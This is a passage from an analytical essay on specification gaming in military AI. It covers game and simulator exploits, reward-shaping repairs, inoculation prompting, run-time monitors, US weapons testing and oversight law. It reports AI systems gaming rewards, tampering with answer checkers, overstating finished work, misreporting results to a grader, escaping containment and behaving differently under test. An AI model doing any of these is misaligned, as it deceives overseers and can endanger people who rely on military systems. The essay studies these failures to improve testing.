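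In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a panel of language models shown only an agent's code and score missed 33 of 505 confirmed exploits (6.5 percent). The highest-scoring methods were often easy to detect, while less direct ones escaped more often. This supports Rudner and Toner's distinction between obvious and subtle failures. The miss rate covers only exploits that another panel of models had confirmed, so it leaves out any that both panels missed.

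### Where the objection is right

The objection is strongest when the outcome is physical and visible to anyone. The best example comes from a simulation close to a defence problem. Lehman and colleagues recount that in 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software had to brake the aircraft quickly without overstraining the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

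The solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain and gave a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good for such a hard problem. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he looked for one in the simulator. An error that produced a believable improvement of 10 percent might not have prompted him to look.

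But the exploit could hardly have survived a trial with a real aircraft, or even with a weight on a real cable. The same goes for an exploit found by a missile that has to hit a target drone on a test range, or by a vehicle that has to cross a field. Such trials would also expose many exploits of a badly designed score, as long as the testers check the real outcome and not the score. For systems like these, the sceptic seems right about the conditions that the trials cover.

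People may see the behaviour and still disagree about whether it is a fault. Everyone who watched the AlphaDogfight final could see the winning agent's head-on attacks, but people argued about whether an air force should want them.

### Which condition is hardest to meet in defence

Secrecy and speed mainly affect the first condition. Secrecy reduces the number of people who can look at a system, and speed prevents anyone from following an engagement as it happens. An armed force can manage both problems, at least in testing, by giving more people clearance and replaying recordings slowly. But it has to choose to spend the time, and it can easily put that off when the system scores well.

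Outcomes that nobody can check are a more serious problem, because they make it harder to judge whether the system is working. After a strike on a building, it may never become clear whether the people inside were the ones the system had named. A network defence tool may report no intrusions because it stopped them all or because it missed them. Being able to check outcomes is probably the hardest condition to meet for software that recommends targets or assesses intelligence. Experienced officers may use such a system every day without anyone learning how often it was wrong.

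In weapons, gaming that appears only in rare combat conditions is harder still to see. Suppose an exploit appears in one engagement in 1,000. A hundred realistic trials would have only about a 10 percent chance of showing it, and a 95 percent chance would take roughly 3,000 trials. A simulator can run that many in an afternoon, but the exploit may depend on a condition that nobody thought to include. An air-defence unit can review every second of its peacetime exercises and still not know what its software would do in a raid by several hundred drones flown by an enemy who has studied that software.

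## The objection that gaming can be engineered away

The objection is that gaming is a fault of immature systems. Engineers can try to remove an exploit once they have seen it, so developers will have fixed the problem long before an armed force relies on the system. The X-62A gives this some support, because its agents kept a safe distance from the other aircraft once their developers had made that part of the task.

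Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in less critical uses long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They mention the circling boat and think agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open world.

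They explicitly exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Anyone who applies their argument to weapons therefore has to check that its assumptions still hold.

### How far low-stakes use helps

This objection assumes that there is time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their model of gradual progress. Each round of driving produced the data for slightly harder driving, and the process took more than two decades. By contrast, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy allows 30 days for adopting a new frontier model.

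The objection also depends on people being able to trace harm to the product that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is fairly easy with vehicles but extremely hard with social-media feeds, where regulators have been slow to act. It is also fairly easy when a missile hits a friendly aircraft. Software that ranks targets or intelligence reports seems closer to a social-media feed, because its mistakes are spread over many decisions that people also helped make.

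Low-stakes tasks also tend to be easier. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current language models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. This is based on one researcher's experience rather than a measured rate, but if it is right, a model could handle months of routine supply requests honestly and begin to cheat when given a campaign plan. Low-stakes use should therefore expose exploits that appear in ordinary work, but is much less likely to expose those that appear only when the task becomes too hard.

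### Repairing the boat's score

Even when designers discover an exploit, removing it can be harder than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode of the boat race lasts up to 1,000 steps. Looping in the lagoon earns 30 points every 10 steps. Following the course earns 20 points every 10 steps, and the boat finishes after 100 steps, which ends the episode. The designers notice the looping and add a bonus of B points for finishing.

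| What the boat does | Original score | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Races straight to the finish | 200 | 200 + B |
| Loops for all 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Loops for 900 steps, then finishes | 2,900 | 2,900 + B |

With any finishing bonus above 100 points, the boat scores highest by looping until the last possible moment and then finishing. Racing straight to the finish earns 2,700 points less, however large the bonus is. A tester who checked only whether the boat finished would conclude that the repair had worked.

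The result changes if the training algorithm multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, as many do. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of more than about 470 points would make the boat race straight to the finish, because a 900-step delay would shrink the bonus to almost nothing. So whether this repair works depends on a training setting that isn't part of the reward function.

Charging the boat 4 points for every step would make racing to the finish, which would lose 200 points, better than looping throughout, which would lose 1,000. But if a wreck also ends the episode, the boat does best to wreck itself immediately. (Li and colleagues' aircraft may have learned to ram its opponent for a similar reason.) The designers could fix this by adding a finishing bonus of more than 200 points, but only if they had thought of the wreck.

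All these changes deal with a particular exploit. Stopping the targets from reappearing would do more, because then no loop through them would keep earning reward, even one that nobody had noticed.

### Making every loop worthless

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had met the same problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with simple numbers. Every move costs 1 point, every move forward earns 3 extra, and reaching the goal earns 100. Moving forward and then back gains a net 1 point, and the agent can repeat this for ever.

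Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general cure for extra rewards of this kind. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure progress towards the goal. Moving from s to a new state s′ then adds the following to the reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1, and over a path from s₀ to s_T nearly everything cancels:

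[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

A loop ends where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move forward, moving back takes away the 3 points that moving forward earned, and the round trip loses 2 points overall. With discounting, the extra rewards may not add up to exactly zero, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that no policy can raise its total by looping, as long as the potential at the end of an episode does not depend on what the agent did.

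The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also showed that other kinds of extra reward can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot reward an agent for repeating a loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route is best.

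This method prevents a whole class of exploits, but it would not have stopped the boat from looping. The theorem guarantees that whatever was optimal under the original reward stays optimal, and in CoastRunners the points for looping were the original reward. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, adding it changes every strategy's total by the same amount, so looping still beats racing by 2,800 points. The designers would first have to replace the game's score with a reward for finishing, and could then safely use progress around the course as a potential to help the boat learn.

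The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross two small grid worlds, one divided by a line of lava. When they gave a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the agents looped and did not learn the task in any of 20 runs. When they used the same distances as a potential, the agents learned it in 17 of 20 runs.

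However, when Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view and measured distance along the shortest path, 3 of 10 runs in the world without lava got stuck in loops and never learned. All 10 runs without extra reward learned. The researchers tested one explanation by changing the potential, but the loops remained, and their cause is still unknown.

Falling into the lava also became more common early in training. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it was zero, so an agent that fell in immediately received a large extra reward. Reaching the goal was still the better policy overall, but with a potential based on straight-line distance, 53 percent of early episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23 percent without the potential. This does no harm in a simulator, but a developer who trained an agent this way on real vehicles could lose many of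 them before the agent learned.

### StarCraft and Pokémon

Two other game cases show how much the difficulty of fixing specification gaming can vary. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, has teams of agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. By default, agents earn reward for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning. Some enemy units have shields that regrow, and Dharna and colleagues report that agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

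Agents also learned to leave their area of control so that the game's built-in program took over, but the sources differ on when. The main text of Dharna and colleagues' catalogue places this exploit after the designers had patched the shield problem. Jakob Foerster, whose account the catalogue quotes, places it in the first experiments, which did not use the extra rewards for damage. If Foerster is right, this is not an example of one repair exposing another exploit.

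Whatever the order, neither repair would have fixed the other problem. The benchmark also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which removes the incentive to farm shields but still rewards agents for handing over to the built-in program, which was fairly good at winning battles. To fix that, the designers had to change what happened at the boundary. Similarly, in hide-and-seek, walls stopped the hiders from running away but did not prevent box surfing.

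The Pokémon case was much easier to fix. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red, so he rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had already seen. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and people kept changing the screen enough to earn rewards. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

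This repair worked well because it changed the definition of novelty, which dealt with all the small animations at once. If Whidden had blocked off the flower bed, the agent might have moved on to another animation, such as a pond. It also helped that the cause was obvious. Dharna and colleagues expect causes to become harder to identify as tasks become more complex, and they recommend continuing to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

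Sceptics can fairly point out that researchers repaired both StarCraft exploits and the Pokémon one. But somebody had to notice each exploit first, and changing the reward or the simulator means retraining the system. Tests of the old version are then weaker evidence about the new one, which may have learned different behaviour.

### Learning the aim from people

If designers are bad at writing rewards, they could have the system learn from people instead. The simplest method is imitation, which trains the system to act as people do. This was one of OpenAI's suggestions for the boat. But imitation depends heavily on the choice of examples. The Minecraft agents that Dharna and colleagues describe learned to craft properly only when they started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human play. Some military tasks have no good examples, because nobody has yet fought off the kind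 of attack that the system is meant for.

Developers can also infer a reward function from demonstrations or people's comparisons, then train a system on it. The system can then outperform the people it learned from, but this brings back the problem of a faulty reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that several reward functions can fit such data equally well, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if the functions lead to the same behaviour, but some may match on everything people demonstrated and differ in a new situation. Combining several kinds of data can narrow the choice.

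*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to let users' satisfaction adjust the reward function as the system learns, so that a small amount of human data could correct a large amount of automatic training, but argues that the plan will not work. One reason to doubt it is that satisfaction is also a proxy. The robot that put its hand in front of the camera had learned to satisfy its judges, and later snapshots of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with their estimate of the grader's preferences.

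Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach, called inverse reward design, in 2017. It treats the reward function that the designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, not as the aim itself:

P(true aim | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true aim) × P(true aim)

Suppose designers reward a supply robot for taking short routes and train it on ground without minefields. They would probably have written the same reward whether or not they minded the robot driving through a minefield. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether they mind, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around minefields.

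This is a promising way to handle situations the designers forgot, but the original tests used small grid worlds. The method also assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment. That was not true for the boat, which circled in the same game OpenAI had chosen for training. A robot that avoids everything its designers did not consider may also be of little use in a war.

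### Training remedies for language models

Developers of language models can use a remedy called inoculation prompting, which has no equivalent for the boat. They add a sentence to the training prompts that requests or justifies the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. If the model learns to cheat during training, it should associate cheating with that sentence and be less likely to cheat without it.

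*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, but they could also tamper with the program that checked their answers. They exploited this loophole in nearly 100 percent of cases when the prompt included the extra sentence, and almost never when it didn't.

The change is impressive for a method that requires so little effort, but it comes from two small models on a simple task. The method also leaves the ability to cheat intact, so an operator who happened to write something similar to the training sentence might bring the cheating back. A model that cheats on nearly every training problem also gets little practice at solving them, which matters if the training was meant to improve the model.

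A related method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), labels the training data with descriptions of how the model's work was evaluated. In principle, a model trained under weak checks could learn how behaviour should change as the checks improve, and then behave as it would under stronger ones. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

Neither method involves finding and closing every loophole in the reward, so both are attractive for large models, whose developers could never inspect every training task by hand. But an armed force that buys a finished model would have to rely on the developer to have used them well.

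### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance takes a different approach, which is to limit what the system can do without changing its aim. A separate monitor predicts whether the learned controller's next action will take the system past a safety limit. If so, a simple backup controller takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a standard formula for the prediction. If q is a quantity such as altitude, v its rate of change and a its acceleration, its value after a short time τ will be about:

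q + vτ + ½aτ²

For example, an aircraft at 1,200 feet descending at a steady 300 feet per second will be at about 900 feet one second later. The monitor must act well before the aircraft reaches its altitude limit, while the backup controller can still recover it.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the method worked in flight tests on a real fighter, the X-62A, also known as VISTA. The monitor enforced altitude bounds, kept the aircraft within a set area and limited the forces on it. It changed the pilot's commands only when they were unsafe, and then as little as possible. The pilot was human, so the tests showed that the monitor can enforce limits in flight, but not how it would perform with a learned controller that constantly operated close to those limits.

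Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar safeguards, including circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. Such safeguards are valuable against gaming because they work even if no one has found the exploit. If a drone cannot leave a test range, no exploit can make it crash into a town 50 miles away.

But a monitor needs a quantity it can measure, a limit engineers can state in advance, and a backup action known to be safe. Engineers have all three for altitude, but often not for the purpose of a mission. No instrument measures whether an air-defence program is protecting the right city. If engineers could compute that reliably during a battle, they could have used it as the reward.

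A monitor that prevented collisions would have stopped the boat from crashing, but the boat would have kept circling. An air-defence program could likewise fire only at permitted targets, from permitted positions and at safe distances, and still use its missiles on easy targets while more dangerous ones got through. Training can also make this gaming more effective. *Learning When to Act* describes a design in which the learning algorithm is supposed to get the best performance it can within the limits. If the reward is wrong, the algorithm will pursue the wrong aim as effectively as those limits allow.

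Designers could add a monitor for lack of progress, which would have caught the circling boat. But they would then have to define progress, and that definition would be another proxy. The monitor would probably work for a race or a delivery, where progress means distance along the route. It would work less well for a patrol, where circling may be what the commander wants.

Limits are also harder to enforce on software agents than on aircraft. An autopilot that controls only the flaps and engine has little opportunity to tamper with its monitor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through flaws in the barrier meant to contain them. A cyber-defence agent's job includes finding flaws in software, so the barrier may be one of the easier things for it to exploit.

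## How military systems are tested before fielding

A defence ministry that buys a trained system has to find out whether the developers removed the exploits. It relies on test and evaluation (T&E), the organised collection and assessment of evidence about a system's performance and safety. In the United States, a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the most realistic tests of major weapons. Its duties date from a 1983 law meant to ensure that weapons work in combat, regardless of pressure to buy them.

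### From prototype to fielding

The table shows the usual path. The stages often overlap, and urgent programmes may shorten or reorder them.

| Stage | Who runs it | What they look at | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | The contractor | Whether the product meets its specifications | The contractor or the government's programme manager |
| Developmental tests | The government programme office | Whether the design works, and how it fails | The programme manager or senior acquisition officials |
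| Operational tests | The services' own test organisations, with ordinary troops | Whether a unit can carry out its missions with the system | No tester, though DOT&E can reject a test plan |
| Fielding decision | Senior officials | Test results, need, cost and schedule | The same officials |
| Monitoring in service | The service that owns the system | Faults, and changes in the system or its surroundings | Commanders and the service |

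Testers advise on whether to field a system, but the decision usually belongs to someone outside the test organisation. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The decision-maker weighs that evaluation against need, cost and schedule. US law bars a major programme from full-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, but does not require the programme to pass. The main power of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is to report its findings to Congress and the defence secretary.

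An operational test produces up to three verdicts. A system is effective if a unit can complete its missions with it, suitable if it is reliable, safe and usable enough to keep in service, and survivable if it can withstand attack, including cyberattack. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated only 4 of 11 systems effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop could easily be chance, because with so few systems a result this poor would occur about one year in five even if the true rate were still 53 percent. The report rated 3 of 13 systems suitable, compared with 48 percent before, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

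By these figures, operational tests find serious faults that earlier stages missed or left unrepaired, but the tests themselves often fall short. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is about normal for the past decade. The reasons included early fielding without any operational test and testing a different version from the one troops received. DOT&E did not have enough data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports.

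Much of the evidence comes from simulation, since nobody can stage every kind of battle on a test range. DOT&E wants programmes to compare their simulators' predictions with physical tests. In fiscal 2025 it approved nearly every plan it received, often with conditions. It rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy, both of which lacked the resources to check their simulations properly. These rejections are encouraging because a system can learn to exploit a false assumption in its simulator, and testers who rely on the same assumption can miss the exploit.

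### The assurance case

Test results don't show by themselves that a system is fit to field. Somebody has to explain why behaviour on a test range is a guide to behaviour in a war. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in three parts, which Richard and colleagues call claims, evidence and argument. An invented air-defence program might have a case like this:

- **Claim:** the program can protect a particular city against raids by up to 40 drones.
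- **Evidence:** it did so in 5,000 simulated raids and in 12 live trials with five drones each.
- **Argument:** the simulator predicted the live trials accurately, it remains accurate for larger raids, and the tested software is the software that troops will use.

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that the simulator remains accurate for larger raids, since no live trial involved more than five drones. Running another 5,000 simulations would add evidence, but it wouldn't make that assumption better supported. Retraining the program after the tests would undermine the last step of the argument.

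Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. Testers normally assume, for example, that they can specify a system's inputs, but an agent chooses which sources to consult. Testers also assume that repeated trials will show how much the results vary, but when each of an agent's outputs becomes its next input, a small early variation can change how the rest of the task unfolds.

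They recommend that testers make narrower claims. Nobody can currently support the claim that an agent is safe for command work in general, but with mature methods a tester might support a claim about one bounded mission, with known variation between runs. The evidence should also expire. For instance, a force might void its test results when the model changes and name an officer who must renew them.

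Since the 1990s, the UK Ministry of Defence has required contractors to supply safety cases, which are assurance cases confined to safety. Its current definition of T&E, which Richard and colleagues adopt, also includes assuring that a system is safe and fit for purpose. However, the quality of a written case depends on the people who challenge it.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

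The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing against adaptive adversaries, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", even in programmes that DOT&E does not oversee. Changes made after the initial operational test need enough testing to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require new tests.

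Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that monitoring is in place and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

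The exemptions from senior review are wide, covering semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by engaging objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon outside the exemptions, but the process still had no track record after seven years.

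For learning systems, the directive's scope matters more than its exemptions. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes a network-defence agent. It probably also excludes a language model that drafts target lists, unless officials treat the model as part of a weapon. Other policies still apply to both, but they are the kinds of system in which reinforcement learning has already reached military users.

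The directive's definition of a failure includes a system's "inability … to perform as intended or designed". Specification gaming would count, because the system does not perform as intended, though the directive never mentions gaming or reward functions. Its examples of causes, such as coding errors, jamming and human error, do not include training on the wrong objective, so a test team that used them as a checklist could overlook that cause. The directive does address one way of gaming its own rules, stating that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

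Scharre (2023) noticed that the 2023 version no longer requires testing to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, since no finite set of tests can guarantee how a complex system will behave. It also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement. The memorandum still includes assurance as one of its four pillars, requiring AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security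 Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

### New law on testing AI

Congress added broader rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1533, the most relevant to testing, creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to assess AI models and requires assessments of major AI systems by 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for the team and June 2027 for a department-wide framework with testing procedures and performance standards.

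Section 1535 requires a steering committee on the future of AI to be set up by April 2026. The committee must analyse risks and report to Congress by the end of January 2027 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the dates). Section 6603 requires testing standards and benchmarks for intelligence agencies' use of widely available models such as ChatGPT or Gemini, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

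All three sections are in force, but their main products are still to come or are due after the purchases they are supposed to govern. A unit that meets the January 2026 strategy's 30-day limit for adopting new models could adopt several generations before the section 1533 framework is due. Until then, it has to rely on existing policies, the developer's own tests and any checks it can finish within a month.

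### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). DOT&E also merged some entries on its oversight list and removed others in 2025, but 173 programmes remained at the end of September.

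The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

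They also worried that the services could avoid some operational tests by using a fast route for buying weapons called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee programmes on that route. These concerns come from the testimony of people whose office had just lost much of its staff, and GAO did not show that any faulty weapon had gone undetected. The share of adequate tests did not fall in fiscal 2025 either, but that year ended only four months after the staff cuts, so most of its tests were probably planned before then.

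Expertise in AI is also scarce. The Pentagon division that promotes the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use, which is a good sign if it means they had looked for them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said that their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to estimate how common these problems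 are across the rest.

### What the public can see of AI programmes

The public can no longer easily follow individual programmes through these stages. In 2026, DOT&E moved its reports, including years of previously public material, behind a login that requires a Pentagon access card. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the official reason is that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since the reports describe vulnerabilities in some detail, but the restriction also denies outside experts the chance to notice a badly chosen measure or an unrealistic test.

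Even the fiscal 2025 report has no entry for the Maven Smart System or for TITAN, the Army's targeting station, though it covers the F-35 fighter, the Javelin missile and dozens of other programmes. Either system may have been tested thoroughly without its owners publishing the tests. But for the AI systems that already influence targeting, an outsider cannot compare the test plan with the training objective or check whether the tested version is the one in use.

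### The case for faster fielding

Defenders of these changes argue that slow testing also leads to deaths, because a drone defence protects nobody while it is still being tested. Hegseth's memo on DOT&E described some of the office's work as redundant, and officials expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own test organisations. Even CNAS, in a paper that warns at length about misaligned AI, calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate.

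ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems, under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. One service must use test results that another has already accepted. Officials can also grant interim approval, but only where testing indicates low or manageable risk, so the memo speeds up testing but still requires it.

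The January strategy's judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" can be expressed as a comparison of expected losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone defence would save two lives a month but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that would eventually kill 20 people. Six more months of tests would find the fault half the time. Waiting would lead to 12 deaths that the defence could have prevented and save one life on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 20), so the commander should field the system now. If the fault would kill 500 people, waiting would save 25 lives on average, more than the 12 lost, so it would be the better choice. The case for waiting is stronger in peacetime, when the system would save few lives each month.

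The strategy's judgement is therefore plausible for a jammer that protects a base under attack, but much less plausible for software that ranks targets across a whole campaign. The calculation also depends on how likely a hidden fault is and how much harm it could do, two things testing is supposed to find out.

DOT&E's own plan for saving time is to reduce or eliminate the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from every stage, including early use by troops. This should reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix. But developers who see operational results early and often can also tune their system to them, and then the final test is no longer fresh. The plan would be safer if testers kept some scenarios hidden from the developers.

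A newer initiative, Project Agincourt, makes combat part of the evaluation. Its leaders wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which autonomous systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also said they would not declare systems ready on paper. Combat is a demanding test of whether a drone flies, survives jamming and reaches its target. Tying purchases to combat performance also gives companies a strong reason to improve whatever the Pentagon counts as performance. If officials count targets hit, for example, a company can win more orders with a drone that seeks out easy targets.

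## Which kinds of gaming those tests would catch

The best reason to trust military testing is that an operational test judges a system by a measure that was not used to train it. Suppose developers gave an air-defence program points for each drone it shot down, and it learned to chase easy targets at the edge of its range. Operational testers would count the drones that reached the city it was defending. The program would do badly on that count, even if the testers knew nothing about its reward function. OpenAI's benchmark for CoastRunners had no such separate measure.

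This argument assumes that testers can find out what really happened, that the exploit will appear in the conditions they choose, that the system behaves in a test as it would on a mission, and that it doesn't change afterwards. The table gives a rough judgement of where somebody would notice each of five kinds of exploit.

| Kind of exploit | Developer and developmental tests | Operational test | Monitoring in service |
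|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in ordinary use | Likely | Very likely, if testers can check the result | Very likely, on the same condition |
| Depends on a flaw that the training and test simulators share | Unlikely in simulation, possible in live trials | Likely only if a live trial reaches the flaw | Likely, after a failed mission |
| Confined to rare conditions | Likely only if testers suspect the trigger | Unlikely by chance | Possible, perhaps after serious harm |
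| Depends on cues that a test is under way | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the test passes for a real mission | Possible |
| Arises after fielding | Too early | Too early | Possible, if someone keeps comparing the system with the tested version |

### Exploits visible in ordinary use

Those tests should catch anything like the circling boat, as well as many exploits of a simulator's physics. Developers should find most of these before the armed force receives the system, and ordinary troops would probably find the rest.

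Software that produces documents is harder to check. Richard and colleagues point out that testers who grade only an agent's final answer miss faults in the earlier steps. For example, an agent told to check three intelligence sources might check one and write as confident a summary as if it had checked all three. It would pass whenever that one source was right. Testers who read the record of its searches would notice, but that takes much longer than grading summaries.

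A reviewer can also see the evidence and dismiss it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in which an automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming those runs, peralice thought the grader had a bug, because the model's account of its work looked honest. But the model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

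### Flaws that two simulators share

Suppose a drone in the training simulator vanishes as soon as a missile hits it. An air-defence program might learn to hold its fire until the drones are directly over the city, where it hits them most reliably. If the test simulator contains the same simplification, it will show a perfectly defended city, although in reality the wreckage would land on people. The testers have chosen the right measure, harm to the city, but their simulator leaves out the harm from wreckage.

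Two simulators can easily share a flaw like this. The same contractor may supply both, or separate teams may rely on the same data about how drones behave. Further contests under the AlphaDogfight rules, for example, could not have shown what losses a real air force would suffer by using the head-on attack.

A live trial is the first real chance to catch the problem, and it works only if somebody records where the wreckage falls. Engineers usually check a simulator by comparing it with a few live trials under typical conditions. That check is less reassuring when a program has trained in the simulator, because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. The program may therefore operate in the very conditions where the simulator is least accurate. It would be better to look for odd behaviour in simulation, such as letting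 drones come unusually close, and stage those situations in live trials.

### Rare conditions and clean records

If a system fails in a proportion p of missions, the probability that n independent trials all go well is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance.

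p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore bound the failure rate near 1 percent. Twelve clean live trials, the number in the invented assurance case for an air-defence program, bound it at only about 22 percent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 25 percent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. Suppose 5 percent of real missions involve heavy jamming and none of the 300 trials did. If the system fails every time under jamming, its overall failure rate could be about 6 percent even though it passed every trial.

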